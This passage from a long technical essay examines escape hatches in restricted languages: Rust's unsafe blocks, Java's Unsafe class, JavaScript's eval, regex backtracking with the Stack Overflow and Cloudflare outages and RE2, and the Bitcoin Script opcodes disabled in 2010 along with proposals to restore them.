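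Comparing two versions of the rule is easier. If the owner raises the limit to $200, the checker can use the same unknown *s* in both versions. It can then prove that the new rule approves everything the old one did, and that the two differ only on refunds from $100 up to $200.

The proof of the $100 limit implicitly assumes that `score` doesn't change `amount`. If the hook can write to the rule's variables, then when a customer asks for $500, it could set `amount` to 50 and return 0.9. The second comparison would then succeed, and the shop would pay out $500.

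Other proofs need stronger assumptions. Suppose the owner adds a second rule, `refuse if score(x) < 0.8`, and wants to know that no request is both approved and refused. This holds if `score` is pure, which means it changes nothing outside itself and always returns the same result for the same input. If it isn't pure, the first rule may get 0.9 and the second 0.7 for the same request.

The owner may also want every request under $100 to get one answer or the other. Even a pure `score` can prevent this, because the usual number type in most languages includes a "not a number" value, which is neither at least 0.8 nor below it. A declared range of 0 to 1 would exclude that value. It would also catch a change of scale, such as a switch by the maintainers of `score` to marks out of 100, which would otherwise let nearly every request pass the 0.8 test.

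Finally, `score` may never return. The rule then approves nothing, so the $100 limit still holds, but the customer gets no answer. Putting the amount test first helps a little in languages that skip the second condition when the first fails, because the rule can then reject a large refund without calling `score`.

### Three kinds of hook

Most parser generators allow inline code, which is general-purpose code written inside the specification. The Increment article explains that the resulting language is still not Turing-complete if the inserted code only does things that don't affect the computation, such as printing output. It also warns that inserted code can break the time and memory limits that the generated program would otherwise obey.

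A registered function is defined outside the specification, which calls it by name. Its author declares what it takes and returns, for example that `score` takes a request and returns a number from 0 to 1. User-defined functions in SQL and the geometric checks that planners call both work this way.

A specification can also call an outside service. It sends the request to another program, often on another machine, and waits for the reply.

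| What the checker would like to assume | Inline code | Registered function | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result has the right type | true if the other language's compiler checks it | true if the host program checks the declaration | true if the caller checks each reply |
| The result is in range | no guarantee | true if the host tests each result | true if the caller tests each reply |
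| The hook doesn't change the rule's data | no guarantee | true if the host passes only a copy | true, because the service receives only a copy |
| The same input gives the same result | no guarantee | the author's word, unless the function's language enforces it | true only for replies that the caller has stored |
| The hook finishes | no guarantee | the author's word, or a time limit | a time limit |

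A service is better isolated than inline code because it cannot access `amount`. But its owner can replace the model behind it at any time, so the same request may later get a different score. Comparing two rule versions is then unreliable unless the shop has stored the old scores.

A time limit ensures the rule always gives an answer, but the answer may depend on how busy the network is. The author also has to decide what happens when time runs out; refusing the refund keeps the $100 limit intact. The same questions arise with Python graders, which score a language model's output during training.

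Where the table relies on the author's unchecked declarations, a false declaration can do more harm than a missing one. If the author wrongly declares `score` pure, the checker proves that no request is both approved and refused, so the owner has no reason to look for such a request.

### Unsafe blocks in Rust

Large-scale studies have counted escape hatches in several general-purpose languages. These languages are already Turing-complete, so their hatches bypass a safety guarantee or some other assumption that tools rely on, not a limit on what programs can compute. Much as in declarative languages, programmers can either stay within the rules and let a tool check the code, or step outside them and take responsibility for it themselves.

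Rust's compiler rejects any program that it can't verify to be free of certain memory errors, including some correct programs. For example, a function that splits a list in two and lets the caller change both halves is safe because the halves don't overlap, but the compiler can't verify this. Rust's standard library therefore implements the function with an `unsafe` block, which permits a few extra operations, such as following a raw memory address.

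The Rust compiler still applies its normal checks to safe code inside an `unsafe` block, according to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*. *Unsafe Impedance* (2024), which rates languages by how hard they make it to write unsafe code, wrongly describes these blocks as switching off all of Rust's safety rules.

*Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) analysed 15,097 crates (Rust packages) from September 2018. It found the `unsafe` keyword in 29.4% of all crates and in 52.5% of the most downloaded ones. Most crates depend on other crates, twelve on average. Another 38% of all crates had no unsafe code themselves but depended on crates that did, and only 27% had none in either their own code or their dependencies. For these figures, the paper counted the standard library as safe, although it also contains unsafe blocks.

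*How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, 2020) tests whether programmers follow the Rust community's advice to use unsafe code sparingly, keep it simple and hide it behind a safe interface. The study sampled 31,867 crates from January 2020 and found that 23.6% used some unsafe feature.

The evidence on whether programmers use unsafe code sparingly is mixed. In 92.3% of all crates, at most 10% of the statements were unsafe. But among crates with any unsafe statements, about a quarter had 20% or more. Most unsafe blocks were small. The median block compiled to 10 basic statements, while a block that only calls an empty function twice compiles to 12.

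How well programmers hide unsafe code is harder to measure. They had made 88% of unsafe functions public, mostly to give other programmers access to libraries in other languages or to hardware, so this figure isn't good evidence of poor encapsulation. In crates whose unsafe functions were all public, only 3.7% of those functions served neither purpose. Of the crates with unsafe functions, 34.7% had no public ones.

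The two studies seem to disagree about why people use the escape hatch. Astrauskas and colleagues report that the most common purpose by far is working with other languages, while Evans and colleagues found that only 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap. Many functions that wrap a C library or a microcontroller are themselves written in Rust, so a count based on the language of the called function misses them.

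The share of crates with unsafe code fell from 29% to 23.6% between the two samples. Astrauskas and colleagues suggest that many of the new crates were applications that didn't need unsafe code, or that a community campaign to remove it had worked. The repository had grown to about 145,000 crates by May 2024, according to the Rust Foundation, so both percentages may be out of date.

### Java's Unsafe class

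Java's escape hatch is the class `sun.misc.Unsafe`. Pressler and Buckley (2024) recount in *JEP 498*, a proposal for changing Java, that it appeared in 2002 for use inside Java's own libraries. Its designers assumed that callers would check every use for safety and safe replacements would follow. But they couldn't restrict the class to Java's own libraries, and developers of outside libraries adopted it for speed and extra power. A single call with a bad memory address can crash the whole Java system running the program.

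*Use at Your Own Risk* (Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues, 2015) searched 86,479 archives of compiled Java code and found 48,490 uses of the class `sun.misc.Unsafe`, all in 817 archives (about 1%). But 21,297 archives depended on the class, directly or through other libraries. That is 25% of the sample, or 45% of the archives that listed their dependencies. (The paper reports 47%, but its counts give 45%.) The count of 21,297 may be too high because listed dependencies can be out of date, or too low because the search missed programs that look up the class by name at run time.

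Warnings didn't prevent this. OpenJDK's *JEP 471* notes that Java's compiler has warned about the class since 2006 and that programmers can't suppress the warning. But the warning appears only when someone compiles code that mentions the class, so a developer who only uses a finished library never sees it.

### Eval in JavaScript

JavaScript's `eval` runs a piece of text as a program. An ordinary call to it can read and change every variable in the surrounding code, like the hook that lowered the refund amount. A tool that analyses the code in advance usually can't determine what the text will be, so it has to assume that any of those variables could change. For the same reason, browsers have to run a slower version of any function that contains `eval`.

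Richards, Hammer and colleagues used a modified browser to record 550,358 calls to `eval` in March 2011 (*The Eval that Men Do*, 2011). They interacted manually with the 100 most popular websites and loaded the top 10,000 automatically. `eval` ran on 82% of the top 100 and 50% of the top 10,000.

Much of this was unnecessary. One of their examples picks a message according to the user's input. The first line below uses `eval`, and the second does the same job without it:

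```
eval("Resource.message_" + input)
Resource["message_" + input]
```

If an attacker gets program text past the site's checks on `input`, the first line runs it, while the second only looks up a name. On the sites the researchers operated by hand, 76% of the texts passed to `eval` belonged to categories that programmers could mostly replace with simpler features. A follow-up paper, *Eval begone!*, describes a tool that helps programmers make these replacements and reports using it to remove `eval` from a real website.

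Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues (2021), in *What We Eval in the Shadows*, analysed 49,296,059 calls to `eval` from 15,401 packages in R, a language for statistics. They judge `eval` to be more pervasive in R than in JavaScript, and arguably more dangerous.

### What keeps a hatch contained

An escape hatch is easier to control if people can find every use of it. Rust's `unsafe` keyword was meant to allow this, and a text search finds every unsafe block in a program's source. JavaScript programmers can't rely on searching for `eval`, because code can call it under another name. Richards and colleagues found that other ways to run text as a program, such as writing a script into the page, were together used more often than `eval`.

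Finding an unsafe block in Rust may not be enough to judge it. Rust's lists can reserve more memory than they currently use, and one unsafe function changes only a list's recorded length. If a programmer sets that length higher than the reserved memory, the failure happens later, when ordinary safe code reads past the end. A reviewer therefore has to read all the code that can affect what an unsafe block relies on.

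For *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust*, McCormack, Dougan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 Rust developers and surveyed another 160. Most tried to keep unsafe code small, hidden and well documented, but they rarely audited the libraries they depended on. Many had used Miri, a tool that finds errors in unsafe code by running it step by step, but most of those were reluctant to use it again because it is slow and lacks important features. Miri also can't detect certain memory errors in code written in other languages, which many unsafe blocks call.

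Declared types capture only part of what a hook needs from its caller. For example, one unsafe function in Rust's standard library takes a memory address and a length, and returns the values stored there as a list. The compiler can check that the length is a whole number but not that the memory holds that many values, so this requirement appears only in the documentation. *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (Cui and Xu, 2023) sorted such requirements into 19 kinds across 416 unsafe functions and found the documentation inconsistent and incomplete.

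Designers can also reduce the need for a hatch by turning its frequent uses into safe built-in features. For example, JavaScript gained `JSON.parse`, which reads JSON data without running it as code. JSON or a closely related format made up 22% to 37% of everything passed to `eval` in the three samples that Richards and colleagues collected.

Java's maintainers went further and are now removing the escape hatch. Java 9 introduced a safe way to work with the fields of objects, and Java 22 did the same for memory outside Java's control. Java 23 marked the old methods for removal. Since Java 24, a program that uses one of them gets a run-time warning that names the library responsible, so the people who run the program can see it too. The maintainers plan to replace the warning with an error in Java 26 or later, and then remove the methods.

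Pressler and Buckley refuse to replace some uses of the escape hatch. For instance, some libraries use it to read array elements in random order without checking that each position exists. The checked version is slightly slower, but they consider the safety worth the slowdown. The maintainers thus looked at how people used the escape hatch, then decided which uses the language should support.

Java treats calls to code in other languages differently, since it can't replace all of that code. The owner of an application can permit such calls for only some modules. Oracle's *Restricted Methods* explains that a call from any other module currently produces a warning, and that the owner can block it instead.

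### Does a hatch protect the core?

One view is that an escape hatch keeps the restricted language small. *Unsafe in Rust* describes the `unsafe` keyword favorably because it makes essentially any program possible in Rust, including the standard library. Rust's designers didn't have to make the compiler able to check whether two halves of a list overlap, because someone could use `unsafe` to write the function that splits the list. Similarly, a hook would have let Woehlke write his recursive path function without asking Bazel's maintainers for a new feature.

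The opposing view is that a hatch removes the reason to keep a restricted language at all. The shop could move its whole rule into the hook:

```
approve if decide(x)
```

The checker still accepts this specification as valid, but it can no longer prove anything about the amount. The owner has lost as much ability to check the specification as if the language itself had been extended.

Programmers often hide unsafe Rust inside functions that look safe, and the two sides interpret this practice differently. Astrauskas and colleagues count it as good design, since callers don't have to think about memory. *Unsafe Impedance* cites it as a reason to place Rust among the languages that do little to discourage unsafe code. Both views are reasonable, because hiding the unsafe code helps callers if it is correct but makes any mistake in it harder to notice.

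Rust's figures support the first view, since most crates contain no unsafe code and few consist mainly of it. But a Rust programmer can compute anything without leaving the safe part of the language. Someone writing a refund rule may need a hook just to average a customer's last ten refunds, so hooks in restricted languages will probably be used more than unsafe code is in Rust. JavaScript programmers also kept using `eval` for tasks that the ordinary language handled well, which is another reason for concern.

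The shop can still keep the most important condition outside the hook, as in `approve if decide(x) and amount < 100`. The checker can then prove again that every approved amount is under 100, as long as `decide` can't change `amount`.

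## Backreferences, runaway matching and the return to linear time in regular expressions

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of texts. Programmers use regexes to search files, check email addresses and filter web traffic. In the original notation, `ab` means *a* followed by *b*, `a|b` means either letter, `a?` means an optional *a*, `a+` means one or more, and `a*` means zero or more. Every such pattern has an equivalent finite-state machine, so regexes started on the lowest level of the ladder described in the first section.

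Then Perl and the languages that copied it added features, including backreferences, which no finite-state machine can handle. Regexes are unusual because part of this growth was later reversed. Since 2006, programmers have built several widely used engines (programs that compare a pattern with a text) that leave out backreferences.

### Thompson's method

*Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) explains a fast matching method that Ken Thompson published in 1968. The engine translates the pattern into a nondeterministic machine with at most one state per symbol. It then reads the text once, keeping a list of every state the machine could be in. With the pattern `abab|abbb` and the text *abbb*, both alternatives are still possible after the first two letters. The third letter rules out `abab`, and the fourth completes `abbb`. The same technique would have solved Woehlke's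 path problem in Bazel.

A state appears on the list at most once, however many routes lead to it. For a pattern of *m* symbols and a text of *n* characters, the work is therefore proportional to *m* × *n*. The engine can save time by storing each list and the list that each character leads to from it. This builds the deterministic machine piece by piece, and the engine can discard pieces if they take up too much memory, so it never needs the full table of 2^*k* states from the first section.

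### A pattern that has to remember

A backreference such as `\1` matches another copy of the text that the first bracketed group matched. The pattern `^(\w+) \1$` matches a text that consists of one word written twice, such as *the the*. `\w` stands for any letter, digit or underscore, and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text.

No finite-state machine can do this. There are infinitely many words but only finitely many states, so two different words *u* and *v* must leave the machine in the same state. The machine then can't accept *u u* and reject *v u*, as the pattern requires. Adding a stack doesn't help, because a stack returns the letters in reverse order.

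Matching with backreferences still always ends, because a group can match only finitely many parts of a text, but it is no longer guaranteed to be fast. Cox notes that the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed match can be checked quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also give quick solutions to a large class of problems that have no known quick method.

The difficulty arises because groups can encode yes-or-no choices. Suppose a host wants to invite Ann or Ben, but not both. This text and pattern express the problem:

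```
text:     x;x;x;x;
pattern:  ^(x?)(x?);(x?)(x?);(\1|\3);(\2|\4);$
```

Either group 1 or group 2 has to match the first *x*. Ann is invited if group 1 matches it and not if group 2 does. Groups 3 and 4 do the same for Ben with the second *x*. The third *x* matches only if group 1 or group 3 holds an *x*, so at least one of Ann and Ben is invited. The fourth matches only if at least one of them isn't. The engine finds a match exactly when some guest list meets both conditions.

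With 50 guests and 100 conditions that each involve three guests, the pattern is only about 2,000 characters long. But there are 2⁵⁰ possible guest lists, and no known method is quick for every set of conditions. The difficulty comes from having many groups. For a single backreference, an engine could try every possible start and end of the group, which is slow but takes only polynomial time.

Thompson's method can't handle backreferences because its list contains the states the machine could be in but not how it reached them. The engine therefore has no record of what group 1 matched.

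### One route at a time

A backtracking engine tries one route through the pattern at a time. When a route fails, the engine goes back to the latest choice and tries the next option. It keeps track of what each group has matched on the current route, so backreferences are easy to add. But it may repeat work many times, because different routes can reach the same state at the same place in the text.

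The pattern `(a+)+$` is a standard example. On the text *aaab*, a simple backtracking engine starts at the first letter and divides the run of *a*s into groups in seven ways:

*aaa*, *aa·a*, *aa*, *a·aa*, *a·a·a*, *a·a*, *a*

Each attempt fails because the engine hasn't reached the end of the text. The engine can divide the first *k* letters of the run into groups in 2^(*k*−1) ways, since each of the *k* − 1 gaps between letters may or may not separate two groups. Adding this up for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives 2^*n* − 1 failed attempts. The engine then starts again from the second letter, the third and so on, which brings the total to 2^(*n*+1) − *n* − 2.

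| Letters *a* before the *b* | Failed attempts from the first letter | Failed attempts from all letters | Thompson's method: 4 pattern symbols × text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 2,036 | 44 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 2,097,130 | 84 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 2,147,483,616 | 124 |

At a hundred million attempts a second, 30 letters take about 21 seconds and 40 take about six hours. The pattern contains no backreference and matches exactly the same texts as `a+$`, so the slowness comes from the engine's method rather than from what the pattern expresses.

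Cox found the same in a test of real engines. He took the pattern `a?` repeated *n* times, followed by *n* letters *a*, and matched it against a string of *n* letters *a*. With *n* at 29, Perl took more than 60 seconds. His own version of Thompson's method, written in fewer than 400 lines of C, took 20 microseconds.

Popular languages ended up with the slower method partly by accident. In the early 1980s Rob Pike wrote a fast engine that could also report what each group had matched, but it came with a version of Unix that few people received. Henry Spencer rewrote the library from scratch using backtracking and put his version in the public domain. It became the basis for the engines in Perl, Python and PCRE, a widely used library that imitates Perl's regexes. Spencer didn't know a faster method existed, though he warned that "replacing the insides of egrep with this code would be a mistake".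 (The Unix search tool egrep used a deterministic machine.)

By 2007 the choice was hard to undo. Users relied on backreferences at least occasionally, the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems included them, and Cox accepted that Perl could no longer remove them. Java's regex interface added another obstacle, an escape hatch that lets programmers substitute arbitrary Java code into the matching process. Cox points out that this requires a backtracking engine.

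### Two outages

On 20 July 2016 the programming forum Stack Overflow went down for 34 minutes. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) quotes the company's explanation. The site used a regex to trim spaces from the start and end of each line. The part that caused the outage amounts to `\s+$`, where `\s` matches any kind of space. Someone had submitted a post with about 20,000 consecutive spaces followed by another character.

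The engine read all 20,000 spaces, failed to find the end of the line, and started again from the second space. It made 20,000 + 19,999 + … + 1 = 200,010,000 checks. (The company's figure, 199,990,000, is slightly too low.) The number of checks grows only quadratically with the number of spaces, but the post was on the home page, so every visit repeated them. The load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, also used the home page to test whether each server was working, and it took the slow servers out of service. Stack Overflow replaced the regex with an ordinary text function.

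Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for other companies' websites, had a larger failure on 2 July 2019. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how an engineer released a firewall rule that reached every Cloudflare server within seconds. Processor use rose to nearly 100%, and Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic. Engineers took 27 minutes to restore it. The rule was in a test mode that blocks nothing, but the servers still had to run it.

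The slow part of the regex was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, where a dot matches any character. The two `.*` before the equals sign can divide the text between them in many ways. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps for the text *x=x*, 33 with two letters after the equals sign, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. For *k* letters, each count equals *k*² + 7*k* + 15, so the growth is again quadratic.

The regex is only one of the eleven causes he lists. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processor use. The tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests but not how much processor time the rules used. The release procedure also allowed a worldwide release in one step.

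Neither company's regex contained a backreference. Thompson's method could have run both unchanged, in time proportional to the length of the text.

### How common slow patterns are

In *The Impact of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in Practice* (2018), Davis, Coghlan and colleagues searched more than half of the modules in the main JavaScript and Python package registries for slow patterns. If a server uses such a pattern, an attacker can cause a denial of service by sending it text that the pattern is slow to process.

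| | npm (JavaScript) | PyPI (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Modules searched | 375,652 | 72,750 |
| Different patterns found | 349,852 | 63,352 |
| Slow patterns | 3,589 (1%) | 704 (1%) |
| Exponential | 245 | 41 |
| Quadratic | 2,638 | 534 |
| Modules with a slow pattern | 13,018 (3%) | 705 (1%) |

Davis and colleagues counted a pattern as slow if the language's own engine needed more than 10 seconds for a text designed to slow it down. Some of these texts had hundreds of thousands of characters, so a site that rejects long inputs would be safe from many of the quadratic patterns. But the researchers also missed some slow patterns, because they skipped those that programs build while running. They excluded slowness caused by backreferences themselves, so their figures measure the slowness caused by backtracking on ordinary repetition.

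Davis's later dissertation, *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (2020), reports that up to 10% of patterns are at risk. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on these attacks, ranks the vulnerability they exploit as the fourth most common type in npm packages. Staicu and Pradel explain in *Freezing the Web* that JavaScript servers are especially exposed because they run in a single thread. One slow match can hold up every other visitor's request.

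Davis and colleagues found that programmers' usual advice to avoid repetition inside repetition, as in `(a+)+`, works badly. Only 12% of the slow npm patterns contained such nesting, and 94% of the npm patterns that did contain it were harmless. The advice is therefore a poor substitute for an engine that guarantees linear-time matching.

### What RE2 refuses

Cox developed RE2 at Google after working on Code Search, a service that let anyone search public source code with a regex. Strangers supplied the patterns, so with a backtracking engine any of them could have tied up Google's servers. *RE2* (2010), Google's announcement of the engine's public release, gives a second reason to avoid backtracking. Backtracking engines can use unlimited stack memory, but Google's programs had fixed-size stacks and crashed when these overflowed. For a given pattern, RE2 takes time proportional to the length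 of the text and uses a fixed amount of stack.

RE2 accepts most of Perl's notation. Google's *RE2, a regular expression library* states that RE2 leaves out any feature for which only backtracking methods are known, such as backreferences and lookarounds. A lookaround checks the text before or after a position without including it in the match. For instance, `[0-9]+(?= kg)` matches the number in *12 kg* but not the one in *12 km*.

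The restrictions have some drawbacks even for patterns that RE2 accepts. RE2 turns `\d{3}` (three digits) into `\d\d\d`, so a large count produces a large machine and may exceed the memory limit. Google also concedes that backtracking can be faster when the first alternative is usually the right one, because RE2 follows all the alternatives at once.

In return, RE2 can analyze a pattern before matching it against any text. Bigtable, a Google database, stores rows sorted by name and lets users filter them with a regex. For the filter `(hello|world)+`, RE2 can compute that every matching name falls between *hello* and *worldworle*, so Bigtable can skip rows outside that range. Backreferences would make this kind of analysis much harder.

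Go's standard regex package and Rust's `regex` crate use the same principles and give the same guarantee. Microsoft's .NET offers both a backtracking and a non-backtracking engine. Its designers made the non-backtracking engine give the same results as the backtracking one, so the system can substitute it when a pattern has no features that require backtracking.

### Lookarounds don't need backtracking

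RE2's stated reason for excluding lookarounds seems overstated. Cox himself wrote in 2007 that a finite-state machine could in principle include them. For example, an engine can match `[0-9]+(?= kg)` in two passes over the text. It first reads from right to left and marks every position where " kg" begins. It then reads from left to right with Thompson's method and accepts a number only if it ends at a marked position.

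The same method works for any lookahead that is itself an ordinary pattern, since the engine can run that pattern backwards. If a lookahead contains another, the engine marks the inner one first. A lookbehind, which checks the preceding text, needs a pass from left to right instead. Each lookaround adds one pass, so the total time is still proportional to pattern length times text length.

The marks take memory that grows with the text, and the engine needs the whole text before it starts. It also needs extra work to report what groups inside a lookaround matched. These may be good reasons for RE2 to refuse lookarounds, but they concern only memory and convenience. Unlike backreferences, which add power that no rewriting can remove, lookarounds are a shorthand in the sense of the first section.

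### Why the retreat worked

One explanation is that few programs need the features RE2 removed. Even so, Daring Fireball's *Russ Cox* (2007) complained that Cox's first demonstration lacked backreferences and all modern regex notation. RE2 restored most of that notation three years later. Cox described the use of backreferences as occasional but gave no count, so it is hard to say how rare they are. The best evidence that people can manage without them is indirect. Google has used RE2 in production since 2006, and Go and Rust adopted the same restriction.

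The consequences of failure probably mattered more. Google chose its own engine and would have suffered if a stranger's pattern had stopped its servers. Cloudflare was in the same position. After the outage, it planned to switch to RE2 or Rust's engine by the end of the month, and its engineers inspected all 3,868 firewall rules by hand in the meantime.

A slow pattern in a package mainly harms the people who run the package on their servers, so its author is less exposed. Davis and colleagues reported slow patterns to the maintainers of 284 modules, and 48 had fixed them by the time of publication. Of those fixes, 35 included a new pattern. Replacing a slow pattern does not prevent the next one written from being just as slow.

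The older engines also stayed available. Google designed RE2 as a near replacement for PCRE in C++ programs, and anyone who needed backreferences could keep using PCRE. Go and Rust were new languages, so their designers had no existing patterns to break. Google's build files were a harder case because the people who wrote them had to give up Python.

But for the same reason, the return to linear time has been only partial. In 2018, Davis and colleagues still listed JavaScript, Python, Java, PHP, Perl and Ruby among the languages whose usual engines can be slow in this way. Some systems instead stop long-running matches with time-outs, which .NET has offered since 2012.

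In 2007, Cox proposed using Thompson's method for every pattern without backreferences and backtracking only for the rest. This would have prevented both outages without removing any features. But a programmer who adds `\1` to a pattern loses the guarantee of linear time without warning, whereas RE2 rejects the pattern with an error.

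## The operations removed from Bitcoin Script and the push to restore them

Bitcoin Script lost fifteen operations in 2010. Users who missed them could not switch to another implementation, as programmers who missed backreferences in RE2 could, because all the computers that check Bitcoin payments have to apply the same rules.

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or company runs. Thousands of computers, called nodes, check every new payment. Each coin carries a short program, written in a language called Script, that states the condition for spending it. Script's instructions work on a stack of byte strings. A script can branch but can't jump backwards, so it never executes more instructions than it contains.

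Usually the spender has to show a particular public key and a signature from the matching secret key. If a coin belongs to Ann, its script stores a hash of her key, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the key:

```
OP_DUP OP_HASH160 <stored hash> OP_EQUALVERIFY OP_CHECKSIG
```

To spend the coin, Ann supplies her signature and her key, and every node runs the script on them:

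| Instruction | Stack afterwards, with the top item last |
|---|---|
| (start) | signature, key |
| `OP_DUP` copies the top item | signature, key, key |
| `OP_HASH160` replaces it with its hash | signature, key, hash of key |
| the script pushes the stored hash | signature, key, hash of key, stored hash |
| `OP_EQUALVERIFY` removes both hashes, or fails if they differ | signature, key |
| `OP_CHECKSIG` checks that the key's owner signed this payment | true |

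### What Nakamoto disabled

In Bitcoin We Trust's *Satoshi Disabled 15 Bitcoin Commands in 2010* (2026) lists the operations that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, switched off:

| Purpose | Operations |
|---|---|
| join and cut byte strings | `OP_CAT`, `OP_SUBSTR`, `OP_LEFT`, `OP_RIGHT` |
| combine bits | `OP_INVERT`, `OP_AND`, `OP_OR`, `OP_XOR` |
| shift bits | `OP_LSHIFT`, `OP_RSHIFT` |
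| multiply and divide | `OP_MUL`, `OP_DIV`, `OP_MOD`, `OP_2MUL`, `OP_2DIV` |

Resource-intensive scripts are a bigger problem for Bitcoin than for most systems because the script's writer pays one fee, but every node has to run the script before it can accept the payment. *A proposal to reintroduce the disabled script opcodes* (Boldyrev, 2017) describes a 2010 bug that let attackers crash some machines with a script.

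People usually explain the loss of `OP_CAT`, which joins the top two items, by a doubling attack. The attacker pushes a single byte, then repeats `OP_DUP` and `OP_CAT`. Each round takes two bytes of script and doubles the item:

| Rounds | Script bytes | Item size without a cap | Item size with a 520-byte cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| 9 | 18 | 512 bytes | 512 bytes |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 bytes | the script fails |
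| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 bytes | |
| 40 | 80 | 1,099,511,627,776 bytes | |

Without a cap on the size of a stack element, 80 bytes of script could make every node store more than a terabyte. Today's cap is 520 bytes, so each copy adds at most that much, and memory use can grow only in proportion to the script's length. Bitcoin Cash Node's *Restore disabled script opcodes, May 2018* (2018) points out that `OP_CAT` leaves the total number of bytes on the stack unchanged. The growth comes from the copying done by `OP_DUP`, which Nakamoto left in place.

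*BIP 347* (Heilman and Sabouri, 2023) calls the doubling explanation "folklore". Bitcoin's code already rejected any joined item above 5,000 bytes, so the attack would have failed at the 13th doubling. Heilman's first draft of *BIP 347* (2023) had given doubling as the reason. Nakamoto may have disabled everything that looked risky, since he removed all the operations in one change titled "misc changes".

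### Controlling where a coin goes next

Much of the demand for a stronger Script concerns covenants, scripts that restrict how a coin's current or next owner may spend it. For example, Ann might want a vault, from which coins can move only to a waiting address. They could leave that address after a week, unless she used a backup key to recover them first. A thief with her everyday key could start a withdrawal, but she would have a week to stop it.

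Rubin (2020) proposes an operation for this purpose, `OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY`, in *BIP 119* (Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 119). A script that uses the operation contains a 32-byte hash of the payment that may spend the coin, including its recipients and amounts. Nodes hash the actual payment and reject it if the two hashes differ.

Heilman and Sabouri want to restore only `OP_CAT`, with the 520-byte cap. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Covenants* notes that programmers can build covenants from the operation, although it isn't one itself. The spender puts the parts of the payment on the stack, and the script joins and hashes them. A specially prepared signature check then succeeds only if those parts match the actual payment, so the script can use them to verify the recipient.

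`OP_CAT` would also let a script check membership in a large group of keys. A Merkle tree hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. To check that a key belongs to the group, a script joins the key's hash to its neighbour's, hashes the result and repeats this at every level. Thirty-two levels cover 4,294,967,296 keys, and Heilman and Sabouri say a transaction for that many keys could stay under 1 KB.

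Some of these computations are still possible with the operations disabled. Heilman and Sabouri cite ColliderScript, a 2024 construction by Heilman, Poelstra and two colleagues, which lets today's Script compute on long strings without `OP_CAT` but requires an enormous amount of computation. For these tasks, `OP_CAT` would mainly reduce that amount.

### A price for every operation

Rusty Russell, who develops software for fast Bitcoin payments, wants to restore all fifteen operations. In *BIP 441* (Russell and Moik, 2026), he and Julian Moik also propose raising the item cap from 520 to 4,000,000 bytes. This would bring back most of the doubling attack, so they add a limit on total work in *BIP 440* (Russell and Moik, 2026).

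Each transaction would get a budget of 10,000 points for every unit of its weight, a measure of size. Copying would use 3 points per byte, most arithmetic 6, and hashing 50, while each signature check would use 500,000 points in total. A block, the batch of transactions that Bitcoin adds about every ten minutes, can weigh up to 4,000,000 units. A full block would therefore have a budget of 40 billion points, enough for the 80,000 signature checks that today's rules already allow.

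An attacker whose transaction weighs 1,000 units has 10 million points. Doubling an item of *L* bytes uses 3*L* points for the copy and 6*L* for the join. Starting from one byte, twenty rounds use 9 × (2²⁰ − 1) = 9,437,175 points and produce an item of about a megabyte. The next copy alone would use another 3,145,728, so the transaction fails. A heavier transaction could complete round 21, but round 22 would exceed the item cap.

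A size cap isn't enough on its own, because the work needed to multiply two numbers grows with the product of their lengths. Multiplying two 8-byte numbers uses 264 points. Two numbers of a million bytes each would fit under the proposed cap, but multiplying them would use about 3.4 trillion points, 84 times the budget of a whole block.

Ethereum, a rival blockchain with a general-purpose language, instead charges users for each step a program takes. Russell and Moik's version of Script would still have no loops, so a tool could often prove in advance that a script will stay within its budget for every input.

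Russell and Moik checked the computational weights they had assigned to operations by filling blocks with the slowest scripts they could build and timing them on 14 machines, including a Raspberry Pi 5. On every machine, the slowest of these blocks took less time than the slowest block possible today.

### Possible slow blocks and profitable ones

Russell and Moik argue that the 2010 restrictions "frustrated the long-held ideal of programmable money without third-party trust". Honolulu Bit Devs' *The Great Script Restoration*, which supports the plan to restore the removed operations, attributes the earlier danger to missing resource limits rather than to the operations themselves.

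A critic in the developer discussion *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (Great Script Restoration)* accepts that attackers can already make slow blocks, but says they have little reason to. If slow scripts became useful, ordinary users would fill blocks with them, and it would become "profitable to make slow blocks". The critic recalls that Bitcoin allowed 4 MB blocks for years before inscriptions, which store pictures and other data on the blockchain, gave people a reason to make them.

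A co-author of the proposal replied in the same discussion that its figures assume the worst case, such as adding two-megabyte numbers, and that smaller items run much faster. This only partly answers the objection, because the average block could get slower even if the slowest possible block doesn't.

*In Bitcoin We Trust* raises a separate worry, that complex scripts could make it profitable for miners, who assemble the blocks, to reorder or censor transactions. A compute budget can't prevent this, because it limits only the work that nodes do. BlockEden.xyz's *Bitcoin's Covenant Renaissance* (2026) credits Script's lack of features with keeping Bitcoin's rules safe from successful attacks. That is plausible, but the absence of successful attacks doesn't show how much is due to the small language and how much to careful review.

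### Who has to agree

Most proposals to extend Script are soft forks, changes that older nodes can accept without an upgrade. BIP 119 gives a meaning to an instruction that now does nothing, and BIP 347 redefines one that now makes a script succeed immediately. Old nodes would therefore accept a payment that broke the rules of Ann's vault. If miners with most of the computing power also ignored the new rules, a thief could empty the vault, so developers want nearly all miners to commit to a change before it takes effect.

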